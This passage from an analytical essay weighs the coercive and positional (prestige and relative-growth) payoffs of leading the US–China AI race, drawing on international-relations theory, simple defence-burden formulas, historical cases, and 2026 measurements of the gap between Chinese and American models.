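Chinese leaders use similar language. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and that officials should face up to the gap and work harder. That October the Communist Party called for China to seize the "commanding heights" in applying AI to industry. The 2026 five-year plan includes more investment in AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations connects this investment with a drive for self-reliance.

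These statements are weak evidence about motives, since a government that wants money for data centres has good reason to talk about a race. Beaumont (2025), in *Rational Illusions*, suggests studying such talk for its effects at home. He looks for comparisons with other countries, labels such as "superpower" or "leader", and sporting metaphors, each of which implies a ranking and a rule for moving up it. A government can benefit from the ranking even if foreigners don't accept it. In the 2000s, for example, the British government called itself a leader in nuclear disarmament while acquiring a new nuclear weapons system, and the claim made the system easier to justify to supporters who disliked nuclear weapons. A government could likewise gain at home from "winning" an AI race that other countries didn't think they had lost.

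### What status does to behaviour

In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko use social identity theory from psychology to explain how a state can seek more status. The theory holds that groups want an identity that is both positive and distinctive. A state can copy those above it in the hope of acceptance (social mobility), try to equal or beat them (social competition), or turn an apparent weakness into a source of pride (social creativity). A review from Air University Press sets out these definitions. The historical evidence runs from Catherine the Great's efforts to westernise Russia to recent Chinese and Russian diplomacy.

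*Prestige Matters*, an April 2010 International Security policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko, applies the theory to the years after the Cold War. In the 1990s China and Russia tried and failed to compete with the United States for prestige. China's missile tests near Taiwan frightened its neighbours, and Russia couldn't find partners for an alliance against Washington. Both then tried to gain standing by being useful. China sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and after the September 2001 attacks Russia shared intelligence and let American military planes cross its territory. When Washington didn't treat Russia as an equal in return, relations soured again.

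All three strategies are visible in AI. Chinese companies have copied American training methods and compete to build the best models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming a game for a few countries and companies. This looks like social creativity, because it offers China a way to stand out by sharing AI rather than by having the best AI.

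Status may not be the motive in any of these cases. Russia had been helping the Taliban's enemies before 2001 and had security reasons to welcome the American campaign. Beaumont points out that scholars often infer a desire for status from the lack of a better explanation, which is risky when a material explanation also fits.

William Wohlforth's *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) draws on psychology and sociology to argue that states compete hardest for status when their capabilities are nearly equal, because nobody can then be sure who ranks higher. When one state is clearly stronger, there is less to fight over. If he is right, prestige should matter most when the AI lead is small or disputed. The current lead is easy to dispute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times as large in the United States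 as in China, but 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones.

In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Jonathan Renshon tested statistically whether war is linked to status deficits, where a state receives less status than it believes it deserves. He measured each state's status from its position in a network of relations between states. States with deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, especially when they ranked low among the states they compared themselves with. Starting a conflict and winning one both raised a state's status over the next five and ten years.

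Renshon's book *Fighting for Status* (2017) added experiments on members of the public and on political and military leaders, along with four historical cases, including Germany's push for world power from 1897 to 1911 and Britain's part in the Suez War. Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, praised the methods but raised doubts about the conclusions. Robert Trager noted that a dissatisfied state is by definition one with much power and little status, so some apparent effects of dissatisfaction could be effects of power. Jack Levy pointed out that Germany gave up its naval race with Britain in 1911–1912, which makes it an odd example of a state willing to fight for status. He also reads the Russian foreign minister's warning of July 1914, that Russia would become a second-rank power if it abandoned Serbia, as mainly about lost influence.

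Wohlforth's theory and Renshon's seem to conflict. Wohlforth's suggests that a leader that pulls far ahead might calm its rival, while Renshon's suggests that it might leave the rival with a larger status deficit. Which happens may depend on the status the rival thinks it deserves. If China fell far behind in AI and accepted it, it would have little cause for grievance. If it believed it had caught up but other countries still treated it as second, Renshon would expect more trouble.

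Unlike prestige won in a laboratory, prestige that the leader wins by defeating a rival is a coercive payoff, because better defences could deny it.

### Mercer's doubts

In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, Jonathan Mercer (2017) argues that states cannot win prestige at all. In his account, policymakers take their own pride or shame as evidence of what others think of their state, without examining what others actually think. When another state succeeds, they have political and psychological reasons to explain its success in ways that don't call for admiration. Each government therefore believes in its own prestige and discounts everyone else's. Mercer concludes that states should avoid costly policies designed to gain prestige.

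His evidence comes from the South African War of 1899–1902, in which Britain defeated two Boer republics. As Beaumont retells it, some members of the British elite thought that fighting successfully so far from home had raised Britain's standing, while others thought that its "uncivilised" methods had lowered it. The two views could not both be right, and neither was based on asking foreigners.

A single war can't show that prestige is always an illusion. After Sputnik, American officials did look at foreign opinion and found that it had moved. Renshon's results also suggest that winners gain something measurable. But other governments may draw closer to a victor because it is powerful, without admiring it, and Mercer's claim is about admiration and the authority that comes with it. It is hard to name a government that made an important concession to Moscow because of Sputnik.

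Even if Mercer is right, prestige can drive a race, because governments that mistake their own pride for other people's respect will still spend money seeking prestige.

### What being first pays

In 1993 two American political scientists disagreed in the journal *International Security* about whether being first brings benefits apart from the feeling. Robert Jervis, in *International Primacy*, asked whether primacy was worth the effort. He defined it as being much more powerful than any other state on crude measures such as national income and the size of the armed forces, which gives a state more influence than any rival over many issues. According to Walt's (2002) summary in *American Primacy*, Jervis argued that primacy is worth less than it used to be because nuclear weapons limit how far great powers can threaten each other, and norms, institutions and a habit of democratic compromise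 regulate their relations.

Huntington (1993), in *Why International Primacy Matters*, found the value of primacy so obvious that he wondered why someone as intelligent as Jervis had raised the question. He thought American primacy was central to the country's welfare and security and to the future of freedom. Much of his worry was that Japan would take economic leadership from the United States. Walt noted nine years later that the American economy was more than twice the size of Japan's.

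On Jervis's view, much of the value of being first used to be coercive, and nuclear deterrence has removed a large part of it. Huntington worried about losing an economic contest, which no deterrent can prevent. Jervis's argument is also weaker for the AI race than it was in 1993, when the likeliest challengers were Japan and Germany, both democracies and American allies. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but they don't share a habit of democratic compromise.

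Walt sided with those who value primacy and listed four benefits: security, tranquillity, prosperity and influence. A calmer and more open world economy also benefits other countries, so much of the tranquillity and prosperity is shared. Influence is the most clearly positional benefit, since the strongest state can set the terms on which it joins international arrangements. Some of Walt's examples of influence, such as the defeat of Iraq in 1991, depended on an opponent's weakness, while others, such as the rescue of the Mexican economy in 1994, needed only money.

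*Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (Drezner 2013) reviews the scholarly evidence on whether and how military primacy brings economic returns.

| Channel | How it would work | What Drezner found |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic favouritism | Investors send their money to the military superpower because it is safest there | Little evidence; military strength attracts investors only up to a point, well short of primacy |
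| Geopolitical favouritism | States under its protection transfer resources to it | Modest evidence, and only for periods with two superpowers |
| Public goods | The superpower keeps the peace and the world economy open, and gains at least as much as others | The strongest evidence, but military power plays only a supporting part |

Drezner concluded that military primacy brings its main benefits only when combined with economic primacy. The dollar's history fits this, since the dollar was already a leading reserve currency in the 1920s, when Britain was still the greater military power.

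Other scholars objected. *Correspondence* (Maass, Norrlof and Drezner, 2014) continued the argument in the same journal, and a reply summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative credits military primacy with an open trading order, foreign investment, the reserve currency and bargaining leverage. The dispute is hard to settle because the United States has had both military and economic primacy for most of the time since 1945.

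Drezner's result is a reason not to add a separate bonus for having the strongest army when estimating the gains from an AI lead. If the leader's economy also pulls ahead, an estimate of its growth already includes most of the gain. If it doesn't, the army will probably bring in little money. But the channel that works only with two superpowers could matter again if the AI race divides the world into an American and a Chinese camp whose members pay for protection.

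### Entering prestige in an estimate

Nobody can reliably put a monetary value on prestige, and if Mercer is right, that value could be close to zero. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking how prestige changes what governments do.

In the earlier example of a bid for AI dominance, sabotage was as likely as not and would mean a loss of 60, so the prize had to be worth more than 60. Suppose the rival's defences have removed every coercive payoff and the expected growth is worth 50. Prestige then makes the difference if the leader's government acts as though being first were worth more than 10, whether or not foreigners really admire it.

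Apollo gives a rough idea of how much a government will spend on knowledge and prestige. In 1966 NASA received over 4 per cent of American federal spending, and the same share in 2025 would be about $280 billion a year. That is probably near the top of the range for these gains alone, because the money also bought rockets, engineering skills and jobs, and because Congress began to cut NASA's budget before anyone had reached the Moon.

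Prestige can also change what the rival does. If Renshon is right that states that feel slighted are more willing to fight, a leader that boasts of its victory might raise the chance of sabotage from 0.5 to 0.6. The prize would then have to be worth more than 90. A government that valued growth at 50 and being first at 20 would go ahead at the lower risk but do better to hold back at the higher one. The size of both effects is uncertain, so an analyst should run the estimate with prestige at zero, at a moderate value and at something like Apollo's level, and report which conclusions change.

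## Checking whether wealth later turns into coercion

An analyst can't simply add the estimated coercive and positional payoffs, because a richer leader can buy more means of coercion. Conversion means turning a positional gain, above all wealth, into those means.

The leader that considered blacking out the rival's cities to win a disputed island had a 0.3 chance of success. The attempt was worth −8, so the leader didn't try and its coercive payoff was zero. Suppose it then outgrows the rival for ten years and spends some of its new wealth on better hackers, which raises the chance to 0.6. The attempt is now worth 34. An analyst who had recorded the growth as a positional gain and the coercive payoff as zero would have missed that the growth made coercion worth attempting.

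An analyst can also count the same gain twice. In an earlier example, a government would pay 100 for a decade of AI growth if the rival stood still and 60 if the rival kept pace, which made 40 positional. But the government may want some of that 40 because it expects to outspend the rival on weapons. The analyst can check by asking what the growth would be worth if the rival stood still and nobody could harm or frighten it. If the answer is 85, only 25 is positional. The other 15 depends on later coercion, and the analyst should leave it out of any total that already includes the coercive payoffs.

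Much of the case for racing to AGI depends on wealth turning into coercive power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list among its assumptions that massive economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. They doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. If it wouldn't, they add, defeat "loses much of its anticipated horror", since the losers might catch up later. Davidson's Forethought article treats outgrowing the world as one route to a decisive strategic advantage, but even a country that produced 99 per cent of the world's goods would have to turn that output into coercive power before it could dominate others.

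### The debate on relative gains

Political scientists have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. A state makes an absolute gain when it ends up better off than before, and a relative gain when it ends up better off compared with another state. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, criticised scholars who thought that international institutions could help states cooperate despite the lack of a world government. Because nobody protects states from each other, he argued, a state may resist a deal that helps it if the deal helps a rival more. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

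U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose a trade deal is worth 10 to the rival and 30 to the leader. With k at 0.3 the rival values the deal at 4 and signs. With k at 0.6 it values the deal at −2 and refuses. Grieco thought that k was always above zero, and that it was larger between old enemies than between allies.

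Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that this worry can block cooperation between two states, but argued that the worry fades when there are more states. Suppose there are ten equal countries and two of them sign the deal. The one that gains 10 falls behind its partner but moves ahead of the other eight. If it refuses, its partner can sign with one of the eight instead, leaving the country that refused behind two others.

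The race between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, because their companies build most of the leading models. Snidal's argument looks stronger for India or Brazil, which could buy AI from either rival. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it.

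### Powell's reasoning

Robert Powell found that existing work explained the disagreement by different assumptions about what states want. One school took states to care mainly about absolute gains, the other mainly about relative gains. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead traced the differences in behaviour to the constraints states face, above all the cost of using force. A blog post for politics students, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), compares this with how economists treat firms. They assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a thousand competitors or none, and explain differences in its behaviour by differences in the market.

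In an invented example, two countries each start with wealth of 100 and care only about how much they end up with. A deal would add 30 to one and 10 to the other, but the country that gained more could then use its advantage to take 40 from the other by force. If they don't sign, they stay equal and neither can win a war.

Suppose fighting costs the attacker 20. After the deal, the richer country gains 40 − 20 = 20 by attacking, so it attacks. The poorer country can foresee that it would end up with 100 + 10 − 40 = 70, less than the 100 it has now, so it refuses the deal and both countries lose the benefits. If fighting costs 60, attacking would leave the richer country 20 worse off, so it doesn't attack. The poorer country ends up with 110, so it accepts the deal, even though its partner gains three times as much.

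The poorer country wanted the same thing in both cases. Someone who saw only its decisions would conclude that it cared about relative gains when fighting meant small losses and stopped caring when fighting meant large ones. In Grieco's formula, k is high when the richer state can turn a gap in wealth into force with acceptable losses. According to the blog post, Powell returned to this in 1994 and argued that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security, so a theory should explain that worry instead of assuming it.

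Reliable defence therefore makes it less harmful for a rival to grow more slowly than the leader. A rival with secure networks and survivable missiles may still be much poorer, but it has less reason to fear how the leader will use its wealth. It can also more safely sign deals that enrich both countries, even if the leader gains more.

The argument covers only worries about force. Grieco objected that Powell's model, though constructive, ignored other important reasons to worry about a gap. A poorer state may have to accept worse terms from a richer one that has no intention of attacking. National pride can matter too, and missile submarines do little to satisfy it. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* observes that politicians and voters seem increasingly concerned with winning against their trade partners, and it quotes Joe Biden's promise in 2020 to use tariffs "to win".

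Arms can also affect bargaining when nobody fights. In Fearon's model (*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, 2018), they affect both who would win a war and how states settle disputes. The blog post describes the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed in 1962. India got less than it wanted, even if goodwill followed. So a well-defended rival could be safe from invasion but still get a little less, year after year, in every dispute over islands and fishing grounds.

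### Trade with a rival

Trade affects security if wealth can become force. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a state can spend its gains from trade on weapons as well as on civilian goods such as schools and parks. A state may therefore prefer no trade to a deal that strongly favours its rival.

The political scientist Joanne Gowa developed this point in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes each partner more productive, which frees people and money for its armed forces. Exporters ignore how a partner's stronger army affects their own country, which benefits if the partner is an ally and is harmed if it is an adversary. Governments therefore have a reason to favour trade with allies. Gowa and Edward Mansfield had found in 1993 that great powers since 1905 had traded more with their allies, especially when the world was divided into two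 camps.

For ordinary goods, the effect of any one deal is small. If a deal raises a rival's income by 1 per cent and the rival spends 3 per cent of its income on arms, its arms spending rises by 0.03 per cent of its income. Over decades, though, the effect can be large. China's economy was about an eighth the size of America's when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and it is now about two thirds as large at market exchange rates, partly because of sales to American customers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's military spending has stayed at around 2 per cent of output throughout, but its navy and missile forces have grown enormously because its output is so much larger.

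Advanced chips and robots are a special case because they can speed up growth. A leader that sells them may help its rival catch up as well as arm itself.

### What it costs to keep up

Whether a rival can stay safe while the leader grows depends partly on how much it has to spend. Let the leader spend a share s of its output Y_A on offence, and let each unit the rival spends on defence offset r units of the leader's offence. To offset everything, the rival must spend sY_A/r. As a share of its own output Y_B, that is

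(s/r)(Y_A/Y_B)

The table sets s at 3 per cent and takes the output ratios from the earlier growth model, in which a leader's economy of 60 and a rival's of 40 grow faster as they get bigger. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Year | Leader's output relative to the rival's | Rival's burden if r = 0.5 | If r = 2 | If r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 9% | 2.25% | 0.15% |
| 20 | 2.25 | 13.5% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
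| 30 | 6 | 36% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 33 | 51 | 306% | 77% | 5% |

With r at 2, the rival can easily afford its defences for twenty years. By year 30 they are a heavy burden, and by year 33 it would have to spend more than three quarters of its output on them, which no country could keep up.

The formula also gives the largest lead that a rival can withstand. If the rival will spend at most a share m of its output, the limit is a ratio of mr/s. With m at 5 per cent and r at 2, the limit is 3.3, which the leader passes in year 26. If the rival will spend 15 per cent, the limit rises to 10, which the leader passes between years 31 and 32, only about five years later.

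Copying helps much more. If the rival copies half of the leader's growth advantage, the output ratio is about 6 instead of 51 when the leader's economy reaches 6,000, and the burden is 9 per cent instead of 77.

These numbers assume that the leader spends a constant share of its output on offence. A leader whose income has grown a hundredfold could easily spend 10 per cent and still live far better than before. Against a rival with a sixth of its output, the rival's burden with r at 2 would then be 30 per cent. But the leader might aim only part of its forces at this rival, in which case only that part should be counted.

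### What raises and lowers the value of defence

A secure nuclear force is the clearest case of a high r. Its owner needs enough warheads for some to survive an attack and reach the leader's cities, but doesn't need to match the leader's tanks, ships or drones. The cost therefore stays roughly fixed as the leader's army grows, and r rises as the leader spends more. France built its force on this idea, which French strategists called the weak deterring the strong. The force now takes about 13 per cent of the French defence budget, or roughly 0.2 per cent of national output.

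North Korea is a more extreme example. The American economy is roughly a thousand times as large, and the United States spends a little over 3 per cent of its output on its armed forces. With r at 2, offsetting all of that would cost North Korea about fifteen times everything it produces. North Korea spends perhaps a quarter of its output on its military and has not been conquered. Even if only a tenth of American military power is relevant to Korea, North Korea's defences must be offsetting more than ten units of American spending for each unit it spends. Geography explains some of this, since Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and so does China's interest in North Korea's survival.

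The leader could lower r by spending on ways to find and destroy the missiles themselves, a possibility Pimpale and Fearon disagree about. It could also attack in ways that nuclear weapons don't deter, such as hacking customs computers. An attacker can choose one weak point, while the defender has to protect all of them. If an attack costs 1 and the defender has to spend 1 at each of ten power stations to stop it, r is 0.1.

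There is also a reason to expect r to fall as the gap grows. A rival with a much smaller economy probably has older technology, and its money buys worse sensors and worse software. If r dropped from 2 to 1 by the time the leader was six times as large, the burden would be 18 per cent instead of 9. An analyst who varies the output ratio and leaves r alone will make large leads look safer for the rival than they are. (A nuclear force is less exposed to this, because an old warhead still destroys a city.)

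### Britain's industrial lead

Industrial Britain is the obvious historical test. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to nearly 20 per cent in 1860. During that rise, Britain fought the First Opium War (1839–1842) to force China to trade on British terms. Steamships, including the iron-hulled Nemesis, could go up Chinese rivers against the wind and tow sailing warships into position. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars.

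Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820 and still nearly twice the size in 1870. Suppose it was four times as large during the war and that Britain spent 3 per cent of its output on offence. With r at 2, China could have defended itself with less than 0.4 per cent of its output. It almost certainly spent more than that on its armies and still lost badly, so r must have been tiny. Total output was a poor predictor of who could coerce whom, and the quality of ships and guns made the difference.

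The same lead did much less against European powers. In July 1863 the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, hinted in Parliament that Denmark would not fight alone if it were attacked. Prussia and Austria attacked the following year and took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, and Britain did not intervene. It made about four times as many manufactured goods as all the German states together, but it had no army that could face the Prussian and Austrian forces.

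This contrast fits Powell, since Britain used force where force was cheap. It could also reflect Britain's choices, because Britain usually spent only 2 or 3 per cent of national income on its forces in this period and might have had a larger army if it had wanted one. Wealth also did not always come before coercion. The East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before British factories had much of a lead over others.

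### Soviet efforts to match a larger economy

The Soviet Union shows how much a country may have to spend to keep up with a richer rival. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked at a little under 60 per cent of the size of the American one in the 1970s and was about half its size in the 1980s. It also estimated that Soviet military spending was 11 to 13 per cent of output in the 1970s and 15 to 17 per cent by the mid-1980s, when the United States spent about 6 per cent. With an output ratio of 2 and s at 6 per cent, the formula gives a burden of 12 per cent if r is 1. The Soviet burden of 15 to 17 per cent therefore implies an r of about three quarters.

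That number is rough because much Soviet spending went on tank armies in Eastern Europe, the border with China and the war in Afghanistan, which had little to do with defending Soviet territory from the Americans. The CIA's figures are also in doubt. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on the military, and many economists now think the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA believed.

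Nobody invaded the Soviet Union, but its military spending came at the expense of investment and consumer goods. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops. Historians disagree about how much military spending contributed to the Soviet collapse, since oil prices had also fallen sharply and central planning worked badly anyway.

Russia's situation in the 1990s is better evidence about what a nuclear force can do. By 1999 the American economy was nearly 50 times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, or about ten times as large after adjusting for lower Russian prices. With s at 3 per cent and r at 2, Russia would have needed to spend 75 per cent of its GDP on defence at a ratio of 50. It spent about 3 per cent, and its army had just lost a war in Chechnya, but the country kept its government and all its territory.

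But Russia lost much of its influence. In March 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former Soviet allies, and twelve days later it began bombing Yugoslavia over Russia's objections. A secure nuclear force seems to have protected what Russia cared about most and little else. This is a weak test of defence, because the United States had no wish to attack Russia. Russia had also inherited its arsenal from a much larger economy, and a state that falls behind without an arsenal might be unable to build one later.

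### How quickly wealth converts

Wealth may turn into military power too slowly for the leader to exploit it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make the best-known argument of this kind in *Engines of Power* (2023). They study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which are useful in nearly every part of an economy. They argue that these technologies affect militaries broadly but slowly, and that much of the benefit comes indirectly, through a more productive economy. Electricity is their main case, and they expect AI to follow a similar path.

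The history of electricity suggests how slowly civilian gains can turn into coercive power. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century and about half by 1920. Cheap electricity also made aluminium cheap, and that aluminium went into the aircraft of the Second World War, some sixty years after the first power stations opened.

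Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies favour armies with a strong industrial base, so an economic lead in AI would eventually matter a great deal militarily. Their argument is about when it would matter.

If both countries need D years to turn output into working forces, their forces in year 33 reflect the ratio of their outputs D years earlier. This delay has a large effect if growth is accelerating.

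| Delay | Output ratio behind the forces of year 33 | Rival's burden with s = 3%, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 77% |
| 1 year | 13.5 | 20% |
| 3 years | 6 | 9% |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 3.9% |

The leader's takeoff ruins the rival if there is no delay, but barely affects the rival's defence budget if the delay is ten years. Even then, the rival faces the larger ratios ten years later unless it has started to catch up.

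Automated industry could shorten the delay. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, largely by converting factories and reassigning workers it already had. Car makers stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942. The country had to retrain millions of people, whereas robots would need only new software and tools. Davidson estimated a one-year doubling time for machines and factories. He later added a note saying that faster doubling seemed more plausible to him because rapid progress in AI software might come first.

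The wartime case mostly involved making more of the weapons that engineers already knew how to design. Electricity took decades because people also had to work out how to use it, and armies likewise have to learn how to use a new weapon and decide whether to trust it. AI might speed up some of that learning through simulation, but a general can't learn from it how a real enemy will react, and a government may be slow to hand decisions about war to software, however good it is. An analyst could reasonably try a delay of one to three years for larger numbers of familiar weapons and ten or more for new ways of fighting.

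The delay also gives the rival warning. If conversion takes three years, a rival that looks at the leader's output in year 30 can work out that it will need to have spent 9 per cent of its own output on defences to be safe in year 33. It might still manage that, at least with tunnels and decoys. If conversion takes one year, the warning comes in year 32, when the burden is already 20 per cent, and the rival can only finish what it has begun to build.

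## Comparing the two kinds across scenarios

Which kind of gain is larger depends on how far behind the rival is, how fast AI makes economies grow and whether the rival can retaliate. The American lead over China in late 2026 is a useful starting point because several organisations have measured it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score. Every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate evaluation in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

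Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough second measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. It also found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months, so closed models must have improved unusually quickly in early 2026. A lag of a few months can therefore still be a large gap in ability.

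Hacking matters most for coercion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as American models from February. On the networks, it did about as well as an American model from the previous November. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The institute warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

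A lead of a few months can make a big difference to what an attacker can do. In July, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser software, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results are better evidence of the gap between the models than of the danger to a real company.

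Other evidence suggests that the lead is longer than Epoch's estimate of seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months because Epoch dates models by their public release, while American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though its data are patchy. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation (training a model on another model's output).

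Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. This is compatible with a lag of seven months because it is a difference in scores, whereas the lag formula needs a time. An analyst could reasonably use seven months and then try four and 14.

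### From models to the economy

Economic gains depend on the lag in using AI, which may be longer or shorter than the lag in models. Most cited figures are only proxies for use.

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. But companies that give their best models away earn little from them, however many factories use them, and user counts don't show whether people use a chatbot for work or for things like finding recipes.

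*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads AI through its industries first, and that China is probably ahead in this. It cites China's 54 per cent share of the world's new industrial robots and over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. However, many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without using recent AI, and download counts don't measure firms' productivity. The article also puts the American lead in models at two to three months, well below every measurement above, and gives no source.

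In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks Americans often make this kind of mistake, treating Chinese ambitions as achievements and single examples as the whole picture.

Price is better evidence that a lagging country could use AI widely. The British institute calculated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was clearly weaker on that test, but a firm that uses AI for routine paperwork may not need a stronger model.

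Armies have the same problem as firms. According to the Cipher Brief article, the American military can take over a year to certify a model. Suppose Chinese forces could use a new Chinese model on the day of its release. Their software would be seven months behind the American frontier, while American soldiers' software would be at least 12 months behind it. The country with the better models would then be at least five months behind in the field.

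### Sudden or gradual leads

The lead of late 2026 may not last in its present form, and writers disagree about what could replace it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden change, and compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr instead expects "a thousand incremental steps." He thinks AI will become powerful in some fields long before others, so no country will be ahead in everything at once. Smarter machines won't bring proportionate gains in biology or strategic decisions, for example, because both involve too many interacting causes and too much chance. Even where AI helps, people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products, which can take years.

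Mazarr's argument is stronger for the economy than for weapons. If AI advances unevenly, it might advance furthest in hacking or in tracking submarines, and a leader could use those capabilities without also being ahead in medicine.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is likely. In their example, a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it's not obvious that it could dominate one at level 29. A leader would therefore need a large gap, which its rivals could prevent by copying published methods, sabotaging data centres or stealing the finished model. Theft is possible because AI companies have reached only the second or third of five security levels, and even the fourth would be hard to reach within months. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly designs better AI, might open a large gap anyway, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum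 think such speed would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage. They call none of these arguments conclusive, partly because better algorithms might let a leader pull away even if extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion about racing depends on leaving out positional gains. They give a country a payoff of 3 if neither side races and 4 if it races alone. Because a decisive advantage is doubtful, they then cut the 4 to 3, which ties racing alone with mutual restraint. But the payoffs only rank the outcomes, so any positional gain would make racing alone the better option. They exclude such gains because a race needs a finishing line and "there is no GDP race". A government that wants to outgrow its rival can still hurry without a finishing line. If positional gains count, their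 case against hurrying rests on the risk of catastrophe, which they think racing increases a great deal.

Delaney has put numbers on the fears behind MAIM. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. If China expected this, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 70 per cent concerns what China would believe, which may differ from what the United States could do. Delaney adds that reaching superintelligence a week before China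 would not be enough, because the size of the lead matters.

He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes the leader almost certain to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so at almost no cost. In the formula for coercion, a decisive advantage puts p close to 1, so the attempt is worth about B − C, or 990 with a prize of 1,000 and a cost of 10. If some of the rival's missiles survive, and even a successful attack carries a one in four chance of losing 5,000, C rises to 1,260 and the attempt is worth about −260, so a leader certain of winning could still do better not to fight.

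### Five scenarios

Comparing coercive and positional gains requires a common scale. Suppose the leader values each 1 per cent that AI adds to its economic lead at 10. Adding 10 per cent is then worth 100, as much as the modest prize in the earlier examples, and doubling the leader's economy relative to the rival's is worth 1,000, as much as lasting domination. This exchange rate and all the other values in the scenarios are illustrative.

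Unless stated otherwise, the leader's economy starts at one and a half times the size of the rival's, the leader spends 3 per cent of its output on offence, and each unit the rival spends on defence offsets two units of the leader's offence spending. An attempt at coercion costs 10, and failure costs another 40. The rival has nuclear weapons but would not use them over a limited demand. Their use would cost the leader 5,000.

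In the ordinary-growth scenario, the rival is seven months behind the leader and AI adds 2 percentage points a year to growth. The leader has a 0.4 chance of using hacking to extract a concession worth 100. If the rival improves its defences, that chance falls to 0.3.

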